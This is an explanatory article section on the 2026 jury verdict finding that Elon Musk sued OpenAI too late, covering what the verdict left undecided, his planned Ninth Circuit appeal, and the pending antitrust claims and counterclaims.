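The jurors began deliberating at 8.30 a.m. At 10.23 a court official handed the judge a note, interrupting a hearing on the remedies she might order. The jury had unanimously found that Musk sued too late.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the unanimous finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". This is consistent with her January order, in which she decided that jurors could reasonably disagree about when Musk discovered the alleged wrong.

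Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told TIME (2026) that reversing the restructuring and returning about $150 billion to the nonprofit would have been "catastrophic" for OpenAI. But even if the jury had found for Musk, the judge could have rejected its advice or chosen a much smaller remedy.

### What the verdict left undecided

The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jury answered only the questions about whether Musk had sued in time. It did not decide whether Musk had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken one, or whether anyone had profited unfairly.

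The jurors decided that Musk had sued too late because he had known, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of before the legal cutoff date. They did not have to decide whether that conduct was lawful, so their finding does not show whether he was wronged.

The jury did not rule on theft or on Musk's motives, but both sides made claims about them. Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury's finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

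The verdict is unlikely to create "a precedent to loot charities", despite Musk's warning quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It depends on what one donor knew and when, and the January order helps donors who sue promptly. The verdict also does not bind the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were not parties and whose power to protect the nonprofit's assets does not depend on when Musk noticed a problem.

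### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when Musk discovered the alleged wrong. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge had given the jury the wrong legal test, but even then he would probably win only a new trial.

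The second phase of the case was also still open after the verdict. It includes antitrust claims by Musk and his company xAI, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thought that three weeks of testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make the antitrust claims easier to prove.

On 26 May Swift reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal. In early December 2026 it was unclear whether they had filed it. A delay would not necessarily mean that Musk had given up, because a party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, unless she enters a separate judgment on the finished ones. A July 2026 appeal at the Ninth Circuit belongs to a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of misappropriating its trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal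 of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).
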